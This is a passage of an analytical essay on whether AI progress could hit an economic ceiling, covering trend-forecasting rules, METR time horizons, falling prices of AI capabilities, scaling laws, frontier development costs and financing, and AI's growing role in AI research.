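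AI may itself be speeding up AI research. METR investigated progress inside Anthropic and concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025 (summarised in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). METR attributed most of the increase to AI doing research and saw no strong diminishing returns. Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and what METR saw often had several plausible interpretations.

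### Alexander's rule for how long a trend will last

In a May 2026 essay in Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander puts the S-curve paper at the top of a list of premature forecasts that a trend would flatten. Energy forecasters predicted year after year that the growth of solar power was about to level out. United Nations demographers kept expecting the fall in birth rates to slow, but it continued at the same pace. Alexander says that all these trends must end eventually, but not at the moment when somebody happens to analyse them.

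He agrees that the end of some trends can be predicted. Someone who knows how fast a disease spreads and how many people can catch it can forecast when an epidemic will peak. He thinks a good engineer could have worked out the airspeed limit of the existing engines, and a good economist could have seen that no country had reason to pay for the next kind. He therefore asks people who expect AI to level off to provide a model of the cause that includes the growth of data centres and the speed of algorithmic progress.

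Without such a model, Alexander recommends Lindy's Law, which means expecting a trend to continue for about as long as it has already lasted. He compares it to finding a geyser with a sign giving the time of its last eruption. Another eruption within the hour is likely if the last one was ten minutes ago, but not if it was 100,000 years ago.

The rule follows from one assumption, that the forecaster comes upon the trend at a random moment in its life. Suppose it has lasted a years so far and will last T years in total. The share already over, a/T, is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The trend ends within the next s years if T is less than a + s, or in other words if the share already over is greater than a/(a + s). So

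chance of ending within s years = 1 − a/(a + s)

Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, which makes a equal to 7. The chance that the trend ends within two years is then 1 − 7/9, or 22%. The chance reaches 50% at seven years, which gives his central forecast. The spread around that forecast is wide, with a 25% chance that the trend ends within two years and four months and a 25% chance that it lasts more than another 21 years.

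The answer also depends on the date from which the trend's age is counted. Alexander's rule uses the time since a trend last changed shape, and according to Epoch AI, AI progress changed shape in 2024. Counted from then, the trend was two years old when he wrote, and the chance of a change within two more years was 50%. That change could be another acceleration, because the rule doesn't predict the direction of a change.

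Airspeed is a good test of the rule. By 1970 the record had been rising for 67 years, since the Wright brothers. The rule would have given even odds that the rise would end by 2037, and a 13% chance that it would end within ten years. Counting from the railways of 1830 instead would have lowered that chance to 7%. In fact the steep climb was already over, and the record has risen by only 6% since.

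A single miss does not refute a rule that gave the event a 13% chance, but the rule's errors follow a pattern. Someone who applied it every year from 1903 to 1970 would have expected the end too early in the first half and too late in the second, with the largest overestimate just before the end. The rule is therefore a poor way to spot a ceiling that is close, though it is a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing about the cause.

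A forecaster in 1970 did not have to rely on the curve alone. The drag near Mach 1, the fuel that Concorde needed and the few hours left to save on an Atlantic crossing were all known or easy to calculate. An analysis of costs and willingness to pay, the kind of model that Alexander asks sceptics to provide, could have predicted the plateau even though the curve could not.

### AI capability has no natural unit

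The shape of a curve also depends on the scale it is plotted on. This causes little trouble for speed, because twice as many kilometres per hour is twice as fast no matter who measures it, and dividing the distance by the speed gives the hours per journey.

Nobody has such a conversion for AI. The table compares two OpenAI models about a year apart. The index score for GPT-6 Astra comes from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and the time horizon comes from Faisal.

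| Model | Epoch Capabilities Index | METR 50% time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 150 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | about 40 hours (a working week) |
| Difference | 16 points | about 17 times as long |

GPT-6 Astra's improvement over GPT-5 is a moderate one on the index, smaller than the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, but a very large one on METR's scale. These results are consistent if each doubling of the time horizon adds about four points to the index. Faisal gives the current doubling time as 3.6 months, which would then add about 13 points a year, close to the 14 that Epoch AI measures. The index behaves roughly like the logarithm of the time horizon, so steady progress appears as a straight line on a graph of the index and as an exponential curve on a graph of the time horizon.

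Neither graph is the correct one. Epoch set its point scale by convention, scoring Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Hours are a real unit, but they measure how long people take to do a task. A task that takes a person ten times as long isn't necessarily ten times as hard, for a person or for a model.

An inflection point can disappear when the scale changes. The S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted has one when the vertical axis shows hours, but not when the axis is logarithmic, because the curve's percentage growth falls from the start and has halved by the date of the supposed inflection. The doubling time is therefore a better warning sign than the shape of the graph. If the time horizon were approaching a fixed limit, each doubling would take longer than the last, but the doubling time has fallen from seven months to less than four.

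That figure is fairly robust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too long or too short. The check could not rule out that METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which would bias the trend.

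Equal percentage increases in the time horizon don't always represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. This could make earlier progress look faster than it was, but it can't explain the growth since early 2025, when the best models were already past 30 minutes.

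In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, and Kinniment and colleagues added longer and more open-ended tasks for the November results. Earlier in the year METR (2026) had noted that its tasks are self-contained, whereas most jobs that take people months require working with others. Different reasonable choices of long tasks could therefore produce quite different trends.

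Models also do worse when the work calls for judgement. In one of the new tests, models designed evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The gap may be very large in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google have released on their internal use of AI. For September 2026, the extrapolation gives a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, which puts those horizons at about 12 and 9 minutes. The 26.7-hour figure was converted from index scores rather than measured directly,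 so the conversion may account for part of the gap. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation implies. A company whose work resembles OpenAI's may therefore see a much flatter curve than METR's when it decides whether a better model is worth the money.

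## How fast does the price of a given AI capability fall?

The cost and value model's results depended heavily on how quickly technical progress lowers the cost of a given level of capability. Outside researchers can't see what AI companies spend on running their models, so they track the price of a given capability, meaning the lowest price at which any model reaches a fixed score on a fixed test. Their estimates of how fast this price falls range from less than twofold to 900-fold a year, largely because the studies measured different things.

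### Following one score over time

Epoch AI published an influential estimate in 2025, based on six tests. One of them, GPQA Diamond, consists of PhD-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. In March 2023, GPT-4 answered 33% correctly, compared with about 25% expected from guessing. For each later date, Epoch AI looked for the cheapest model that scored at least 33%. The table shows each model that set a new low price.

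| Date | Model | Price per million tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 |

Epoch AI then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the price, which gives a 40-fold fall per year. Using only the first and last prices would give 27-fold, but the fit also includes the four models in between. Almost all the fall came in the first 14 months, and the price barely changed in the last seven.

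Across all the tests and scores, prices fell by between ninefold and 900-fold a year. The fastest fall was in the price of matching GPT-4o's score on the same science questions, but that estimate is based on only four models released within seven months. The fitted price fell about 53-fold in that time, which would be roughly 900-fold if it continued for a full year. Epoch AI warned that the fastest falls it found were recent and might not last.

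The last of those four models was Phi 4, a small Microsoft model that cost $0.12 per million tokens. But on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers, the cheapest model that matched GPT-4o at the end of December 2024 was DeepSeek-V3, at $0.48. A cheap model can equal an expensive one on an exam without being as good in general use, so the price of passing the exam may fall faster than the price of an equally useful model.

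### The price of a whole task

The price per token can also be misleading because reasoning models often use far more tokens to answer the same question. The philosopher Toby Ord argued that users would bear this extra expense for a long time. He thinks training by trial and error improves models mainly by teaching them to make good use of longer outputs, which users pay for each time they ask a question.

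Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* (2026) agrees that new abilities are often expensive at first but argues that they don't stay that way. In April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December GPT-5.2 matched that score with about 5 million tokens. Each token cost nearly three times as much, but the whole run cost about a third as much, equivalent to a fivefold fall in a year. The article puts the general trend very roughly at five- to tenfold a year. It also considers the 2025 analysis poor evidence on this question, because that analysis did not account for reasoning models and was probably unusually vulnerable to models tuned to the tests.

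Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, priced whole test runs from April 2024 to November 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price per token available at the time, and then fitted

ln(cost of run) = β₀ + β₁·ln(s/(1 − s)) + β₂t

where s is the score as a fraction and t is the date in years. The middle term allows for the higher cost of better scores. It stretches the scale near 100%, where each further point is harder to gain. That leaves β₂ to measure how the cost of a fixed score changes each year. If β₂ is −1.67, for example, the cost falls by a factor of exp(1.67), or about 5.3.

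That was the result for GPQA Diamond. On AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, the cost fell 11.7-fold a year. Both figures exclude any model that was worse and more expensive than an earlier one, since a buyer would have no reason to choose it. With those models included, the cost fell 3.8-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 7-fold on AIME. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix faults in real software, the estimate was a 4.7-fold annual fall, but it came from only 13 data points and its uncertainty range ran from a 32-fold fall to a rise of nearly 50%.

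A newer Epoch AI study, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), covers a longer period. It reports the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess. On average, that cost fell 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. It fell 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics and 7- to 10-fold in games.

In their most striking example, the price fell much faster than average. In January 2025 a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do the same for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold fall, or more than 80-fold a year.

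On coding tests, the estimated rate of price decline depends heavily on how the trend line is fitted. The cost of a given score on WeirdML, the set of machine-learning problems, halved about every two months between mid-2023 and mid-2025, a 64-fold fall per year. But the points are scattered, and the estimate is 33-fold if the line minimises errors in cost and about 146-fold if it minimises errors in date. For Aider Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises with only about a year of cost data, the same two methods give 31-fold and more than 3,000-fold. Evidence like this is enough to show that costs fell very quickly, but not to estimate a useful annual rate.

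### New abilities get cheaper faster than old ones

The age of the capability explains much of the remaining disagreement. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a score is falling 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Gundlach and colleagues see a similar pattern when they group models by GPQA Diamond score. The price fell 31-fold a year in the highest group and 1.7-fold a year in the lowest. A study that looks mostly at new records will therefore report a faster fall than one that follows older levels.

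The price of a newly reached score falls quickly at first and then more slowly, so a forecast that extends the early rate several years ahead will probably be far too low. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a score can charge a premium until rivals catch up. In their explanation, the price falls quickly as the premium disappears, then more slowly once only technical improvements are lowering it.

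### A price index with a much slower fall

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, measured prices across the whole market instead of only the cheapest model at each capability level. Statistics offices face a similar problem when they track computer prices, since this year's laptop may cost the same as last year's but do more. One solution is to estimate how much buyers pay for extra quality and then work out how prices change at constant quality. Zhu combined scores from 64 benchmarks into one measure of capability and compared it with list prices from January 2025 to July 2026.

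The price per token for a given level of capability fell by about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold, with an uncertainty range from 10% to 59%. The prices of individual models fell by only 7% a year. Companies rarely cut the price of an existing model by much, but they keep releasing better ones at similar prices. The fall therefore came in jumps, with half of it in two months, February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data.

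An index of all models should fall more slowly than the price of the cheapest, but this does not explain the whole gap. Zhu found that even the lowest price per token fell only 37% a year among models above the median capability of January 2025, and 57% a year among those that would have been in the top quarter. Part of the gap may come from measuring the price per token instead of per task. In the FrontierMath example, the price per token nearly tripled while the cost of the work fell by two thirds, and an index of token prices would miss that saving.

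Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task but could not establish whether it had fallen. The token counts came from a single round of measurements in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to all earlier months. The data also included only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch AI's newest study, too few to refute the 13-fold figure. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, an August 2026 article that also uses measured costs per task, puts the fall at about 30-fold over the previous year.

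The index also depends on how the models are weighted. Zhu had 2025 usage data from one marketplace for 56 models, and their quality-adjusted prices fell about sevenfold a year. When Zhu gave more weight to the most-used models, the fall was more than 20-fold. Customers on that marketplace seem to have bought mainly where prices were dropping fastest, although this check covers few models and a single year.

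Tuning models to the tests could push the estimate the other way. Zhu looked for signs that models had seen test questions during training and flagged six of the ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones. Removing these six barely changed the ranking of the models, but the estimated yearly price fall shrank from 40% to 29%, with an uncertainty range that included no fall at all. The estimate changed because the index depends on the distances between models as well as their order, and AI capability has no natural unit for measuring those distances.

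Zhu's index did not fall between January and July 2026. If costs had really stopped falling, AI would meet one of the two conditions for a lasting plateau. But seven months is too short to tell, and the uncertainty range includes a 17% fall. GPT-5.6 Luna, which reached o3's score so cheaply, also came out around the end of that period.

### Where the savings come from

Gundlach and colleagues divide the fall in prices among better hardware, better algorithms and stronger competition. They begin with open-weight models, which anyone can run because the developers publish the numbers that make up the model. Many companies sell access to the same open-weight model, so none can charge much more than the model costs to run. The fall in open-weight prices should therefore mostly reflect technical progress. An earlier estimate found that hardware of a given performance gets 30% cheaper each year,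 which accounts for a factor of about 1.4. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the rest of the open-weight fall to algorithms, broadly defined to include better training data and smaller models. They attribute any further fall in prices across all models to competition.

| Source of the yearly fall | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Better hardware | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Better algorithms | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |
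| Competition | 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| All three multiplied together | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |

The estimate for algorithms is nearly the same on both tests, but the estimate for competition differs a lot. Both estimates are imprecise. On GPQA Diamond, for example, the price for open-weight models could be falling anywhere from 2.2-fold to 9.6-fold a year, so competition's share could be much larger than estimated or close to zero.

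Smaller models are an important part of the algorithmic gain. The computation needed for each token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters (the numbers that make up the model) used for that token. In an earlier analysis, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues separated methods that reduce this number, such as training a small model to imitate a large one (distillation), from methods that make each parameter cheaper to run, such as storing intermediate results so that the model doesn't have to recompute them.

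These savings may not continue at the same rate. The Epoch AI reply to Ord says there is probably a size below which no model can have strong general abilities, however well its developers train it. It adds that heavily distilled models tend to be brittle and do better on benchmarks than elsewhere. Distillation also requires a large model for the smaller one to imitate. If companies stopped building better frontier models because too few customers would pay for them, they would lose one of the main ways of making good models cheap.

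### When prices and costs part ways

Falling prices are good evidence of falling costs only if profit margins stay about the same. Suppose a task costs a provider $2 to run and sells for $10. If rivals force the provider to charge $2, the price falls fivefold without any technical progress. In their earlier analysis, Gundlach and colleagues suspected that competition explained much of the 100-fold and 1,000-fold price falls reported in other studies. They pointed out that falls caused by competition must end once prices reach the competitive level, while technical progress could continue for longer.

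Subsidies can also distort prices. Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's article, objected that investors have covered large losses at AI companies, so some of the fall in prices may come from selling below cost. But a provider that always charges half its costs lowers its prices exactly as fast as its costs fall, so subsidies make the trend misleading only if they cover a growing share of costs.

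Even a large subsidy could not explain all of the fall that Roodman and Bye report. A 13-fold yearly fall makes a task about 2,200 times cheaper after three years. If providers broke even at the start and charged only a tenth of their costs at the end, those costs would still have fallen 220-fold, or sixfold a year. Subsidies are a stronger objection to Zhu's 40%, because a price could fall by that much in a year with no change in cost. List prices also leave out discounts for large customers, and Zhu could not tell whether these had grown or shrunk.

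### What cheaper copies do to a ceiling

The table shows what would happen to a task that costs $1,000 today, if the price kept falling at a steady rate.

| Yearly fall | After one year | After two years | After three years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | $600 | $360 | $216 |
| Fivefold | $200 | $40 | $8 |
| Tenfold | $100 | $10 | $1 |

A buyer who would pay at most $100 for the task would wait about four and a half years in the first case, 17 months in the second and one year in the third. At the faster rates, a capability that is too expensive at first soon becomes affordable, so an economic ceiling would only delay its use.

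Concorde's fares, by contrast, rose. If its 2003 return fare of about £8,000 had fallen fivefold a year, a ticket would have cost £64 three years later, and travel speeds might well have kept rising. Any aircraft flying at Concorde's speed has to overcome drag, so nobody could build a small, cheap one that flew as fast on a hundredth of the fuel. AI developers, however, have repeatedly built small models that match the test scores of much larger ones.

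The studies' disagreement matters a great deal in the cost and value model. Suppose again that each step of capability quadruples the cost and closes half of the remaining gap in value. If costs fall 13-fold a year, the best level for a buyer rises by 1.2 steps a year. If costs fall by 40% a year, it rises by only a quarter of a step a year.

All these studies measure how the price of a capability changes after somebody has built a model with it, so they can't show that the next capability will be worth building. The price of the best performance has risen. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running whichever model held the record on a test rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because record-setting models were larger and reasoned at greater length. When they held the cost of a run constant, scores on GPQA Diamond improved only about half as fast, although cost mattered much less on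 the mathematics and software tests.

Fast price falls also make it harder to recover the cost of development. Suppose a company releases a model with a new ability, has to match the falling market price, and sells the same amount of use every month. If the price falls 13-fold a year, the model's total future revenue equals less than five months of sales at the launch price. If it falls fivefold, the total equals about seven and a half months. Growing use could make up the difference, but it would have to grow as fast as the price falls just to keep revenue from shrinking.

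## Does each advance at the frontier cost more to develop?

If methods and chips stayed the same, each advance in AI would cost several times as much to develop as the one before. Both keep improving, which offsets much of the increase, but the largest developers still spend three to four times more on computing every year. Development costs ruined Concorde as a business, and AI companies have little time to recover theirs if rivals can undercut them within months.

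### Scaling laws

In the first stage of training, pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Researchers measure its prediction error with a number called the loss. They have found that the loss falls in a regular way as the computation used for training rises, and they call a formula for this relationship a scaling law. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use this one:

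loss = 1070/C^0.155 + 1.7

C is the number of arithmetic operations in training. The 1.7 is error that no amount of computation removes, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The first term is the reducible error, and each tenfold increase in computation removes 30% of what remains of it.

| Training operations | Reducible loss | Reduction from this step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10²³ | 0.291 | |
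| 10²⁴ | 0.204 | 0.087 |
| 10²⁵ | 0.143 | 0.061 |
| 10²⁶ | 0.100 | 0.043 |
| 10²⁷ | 0.070 | 0.030 |

The last step in the table adds a thousand times as many operations as the first but reduces the loss by only about a third as much. Halving the reducible loss takes about 87 times the computation (2^(1/0.155)). By comparison, doubling an aircraft's speed only quadruples its fuel use per kilometre under the square law for drag.

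*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) connects the loss to mistakes on real tasks, which matter more to customers. If a model has to get a long run of tokens right, its chance of failing is roughly the reducible loss multiplied by the number of tokens, as long as that chance is small. Halving the failure rate therefore also takes about 90 times the computation. A model that fails one task in ten would need about 90 times as much training computation to fail one in twenty, and about 8,000 times as much to fail one in forty.

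Toby Ord regards the returns to scaling AI training as extremely poor. He writes in *The Scaling Series* that OpenAI increased pretraining compute about a millionfold between GPT-1 and GPT-4, then by another factor of ten for GPT-4.5, which it quietly retired. Developers then turned to reinforcement learning, the training by trial and error behind reasoning models, which Ord argues scales even worse. A model gets feedback on every token in pretraining, but in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens before getting feedback on whether its final answer was right. Ord estimates that this change cut the information a model can learn from an hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

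However, a little information about which lines of reasoning succeed may improve a model more than a lot of information about how to spell surnames. Capability has also risen faster since reasoning models appeared. Ord attributes some of this early success to the fact that reinforcement learning began as a tiny part of the cost of training, so a company could increase it tenfold or even a hundredfold before the total cost doubled. But once reinforcement learning makes up most of the cost, another tenfold increase raises the total nearly tenfold.

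### Would a small budget catch up?

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson use the scaling law to compare a leading developer with a "meek" one that always spends $1,000 on training. The leader also starts at $1,000 but multiplies its spending by 3.57 every year. For both developers, chips do 1.4 times as much computation per dollar each year, and algorithms get 2.8 times as much out of the same computation. The table applies the paper's formula to both developers over ten years.

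| Year | Leader's spending | Reducible loss, fixed budget | Reducible loss, leader | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0 |
| 1 | $3,570 | 0.688 | 0.565 | 0.123 |
| 3 | $45,000 | 0.450 | 0.249 | 0.201 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.295 | 0.110 | 0.185 |
| 10 | $336 million | 0.102 | 0.014 | 0.088 |

The gap between the leader and the meek developer peaks after about three years and four months, then shrinks. By year ten, the leader spends $336 million for less than half the advantage it got for $45,000 in year three. The leader has almost no reducible loss left, while the meek developer is still improving. If buyers cared about this gap, the largest training runs would eventually stop being worth their cost, which would be an economic ceiling.

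Whether the lead shrinks depends on how one measures it. The meek model's reducible loss is 1.8 times the leader's in year three and 7.2 times in year ten, so a customer who cares about how many times more often the meek model fails would see the leader pulling further ahead.

Fogelson and colleagues, who include all three *Meek Models* researchers, turn this into a general rule. On any measure with a maximum, such as a benchmark that stops at 100%, the gap between the two developers eventually disappears. On a measure without a maximum, it disappears only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computation, which is extremely slow. In their example, one software engineer checks an AI model's code every few hours and wants it to be correct, so the best possible result is 100%. Another wants to hand over the longest task the model can complete with an acceptable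 error rate, and that length has no upper limit. The first engineer will eventually see little reason to pay for the leading model, but the second may always have a reason to.

Gundlach and colleagues also looked for convergence in real data. On MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test, models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens were catching up with the best models. But when they compared models by number of parameters, a rough guide to training computation, the gap seemed constant or even growing. They are unsure whether their theory applies to reinforcement learning, because the theory assumes that models only learn to imitate a fixed body of text. They add that a tiny advantage can decide a contest, as in a running race.

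The theory also assumes that every developer gets the same improvements in algorithms. Some methods help much more in large training runs than in small ones, as Davidson (2026) discusses in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*. Companies also keep many of their methods secret. Anthropic removed evidence from METR's assessment of its research, saying that the information could help other AI developers move faster. For both reasons, a developer with $1,000 would improve more slowly than the table assumes.

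### How much efficiency offsets

Algorithms may be improving faster than the 2.8-fold a year used in the *Meek Models* calculation. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about six each year. If chips also provide 1.4 times as much computation per dollar each year, the cost of reaching that capability falls by a factor of about 8.4 a year.

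The cost of an advance depends on how soon the developer wants it. If a company's next model needs ten times the computation of its last one, it would cost ten times as much as the last one to build today, but only 1.2 times as much a year later. A company that wanted the equivalent of a hundredfold increase in computation every year would still have to raise its spending twelvefold each year.

If training budgets grow fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, and efficiency adds a further 8.4-fold, efficiency accounts for 57% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. Freezing budgets would therefore slow progress but not stop it. Efficiency gains might slow too, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also take computing power.

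Anthropic has published some evidence that efficiency matters this much. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), reported that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), quotes Anthropic as adding that many used "considerably less" and notes that the count includes reinforcement learning. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, though he considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

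The claim covers only "most" Claude models, and a reply to the post points out that the largest may have used more than 10²⁶ FLOPs. Anthropic may also be atypical. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals but cannot see their figures.

### One training run and the whole research bill

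A training run of 10²⁶ operations costs little compared with what AI companies spend. Gundlach and colleagues assume about 10¹⁷ operations per dollar, based on a 2021 estimate, which would put the run at $1 billion. If better hardware has since raised that figure 1.4-fold a year, the run would cost about $190 million in 2026. This rough calculation leaves out salaries, data and every experiment before the run.

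Company budgets are far larger. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. It spent $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year, and Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026. These totals include inference for customers as well as research, so they overstate the cost of developing models.

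The roughly $10 billion in OpenAI's leaked accounts is closer to a development cost, but it presumably covers more than one model. Research can also take most of a smaller company's budget. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese developer Z.ai put 58% of its spending in the first half of 2025 into computing for research and training. Anthropic's total costs in 2025 were about $9.7 billion, judging by a forecast of $5.2 billion in losses on $4.5 billion in revenue.

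A company that spent only a few hundred million dollars on a model's final training run would also have to pay for the failed ideas and small trials that made the run possible. A rival who copied the finished method could avoid much of that expense. The total cost matters more for an economic ceiling than the cost of the final run, because a company will keep developing new models only if its customers eventually pay for the whole research programme.

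Spending can't keep growing this fast for long. Anthropic's third-quarter spending comes to about $40 billion a year. If that quadrupled every year, it would reach $160 billion after one year, $640 billion after two and $2.6 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI puts the whole industry's investment in AI equipment and buildings at close to $1 trillion a year, and says that a much faster build-up would require dramatic economic changes.

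### Spreading the cost over many users

A large development bill is less of a problem if enough people share it. Suppose a model costs $10 billion to develop and 5 cents per task to run.

| Tasks over the model's life | Development cost per task | Total cost per task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion | $10.00 | $10.05 |
| 10 billion | $1.00 | $1.05 |
| 100 billion | $0.10 | $0.15 |
| 1 trillion | $0.01 | $0.06 |

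A trillion tasks is plausible. OpenAI's models have more than one billion active users, according to its *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), and a billion people doing three tasks a day would reach a trillion in eleven months. At that volume, the $10 billion adds only a cent to each task.

Concorde's makers could also have spread their development costs by selling more aircraft, but its operators would still have had to pay for each flight. Even with a million more passengers, the aircraft would have burned about 900 litres of fuel per seat to cross the Atlantic. AI avoids this problem only while inference stays cheap. If the model in the example had to reason a hundred times longer, each task would cost $5 to run, however many customers there were. Ord makes this point about reasoning models, whose inference costs companies can't offset by serving more customers.

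Growth in the number of users can't keep pace with development costs that rise fivefold with each model. With a billion users, a $10 billion model costs $10 per user to develop. The next two models, at $50 billion and $250 billion, would cost $50 and $250 per user. Even if all eight billion people on Earth became users, that eightfold increase would not cover the 25-fold increase in cost. Revenue per user would have to grow, or efficiency gains would have to limit development costs.

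### Who pays before the revenue arrives

Governments paid to develop Concorde and later wrote the money off, whereas AI companies rely mostly on investors, suppliers and lenders who expect a profit. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines Anthropic's use of such financing. In November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year, Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. By the following August, Epoch AI could identify nearly $50 billion of debt connected with the project.

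The largest part, $34.5 billion, pays for AI chips designed by Google. A company created for the purpose borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover money from the chips. Broadcom, a supplier that profits from the project, has promised to cover most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt. Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centres, and Google partly guarantees the rent.

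The interest rates give some idea of how lenders see the risk. The largest group of lenders with Broadcom's support receives 5.75% a year, while the lenders without it, who are also repaid last, receive 8.5%. Epoch AI concluded that a lack of finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing growth, partly because Anthropic's revenue had risen to more than $47 billion a year by May 2026.

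That analysis came before AI shares fell in the autumn of 2026. Lower share prices make it more expensive for companies to raise money by selling shares. They may also make guarantees from suppliers harder to obtain, if the suppliers' shares have fallen too.

Higher interest rates alone would probably not stop the build-up. If the $24 billion of debt at 5.75% had cost 8.5% instead, the extra interest would have been $660 million a year, less than 2% of Anthropic's current rate of spending on computing. The greater danger is that lenders refuse to fund the next, much larger project. Their refusal could impose a ceiling before customers could show what they would pay for a better model.

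The fall in share prices is weak evidence about what capability is worth, since shares can drop because investors had expected too much or because a rival looks stronger. If investors do lose their money, the data centres and models will still exist, and somebody can buy them cheaply and run them at a profit. Airlines did much the same with Concorde after governments had paid for it. But nobody built a successor, and a serious loss of confidence could likewise end the development of more expensive models while leaving AI in wide use.

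### Can AI make its own development cheaper?

An AI model can help develop the next one by writing code, running experiments and looking for better training methods, whereas a faster aircraft doesn't help engineers design its successor. If AI models do this well, each advance could lower the cost of the next, and the comparison with aircraft would fail on its most important point.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. His argument starts from mathematics, where models went from struggling with school competitions to solving famous open problems in about two years. They did especially well on clearly defined problems, where they could try many ideas and connect methods from different fields. Critics reply that models still rarely ask deep new questions.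 Patel thinks this matters less for AI research, because developers mainly want to know whether a change makes training cheaper or a model better. They can often measure that without understanding why the change works.

One objection is that good measurements are hard to design, since a model can learn to score well without becoming more useful. Patel (2026) replies in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that the loss on text the model has not seen measures progress in pretraining directly. He also describes a study comparing training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026, in which better data explained more of the progress than better designs. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering and from generating artificial examples, which AI researchers can do without expertise in other fields. But pretraining loss is an incomplete guide because, as Kaplan points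 out, it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to solve scientific problems and write code.

AI is already saving its developers some money. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol helped rewrite the software that runs its models, which cut the cost of serving customers by 20%. Patel cites Anthropic's estimate that Claude led more than 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. But using AI for research also costs money. Among OpenAI's research staff, the heaviest tenth of users each went from using about $1,000 of coding agents a day to more than $7,000 over one summer. At $7,000 a day, a year of 250 working days comes to $1.75 million per person.

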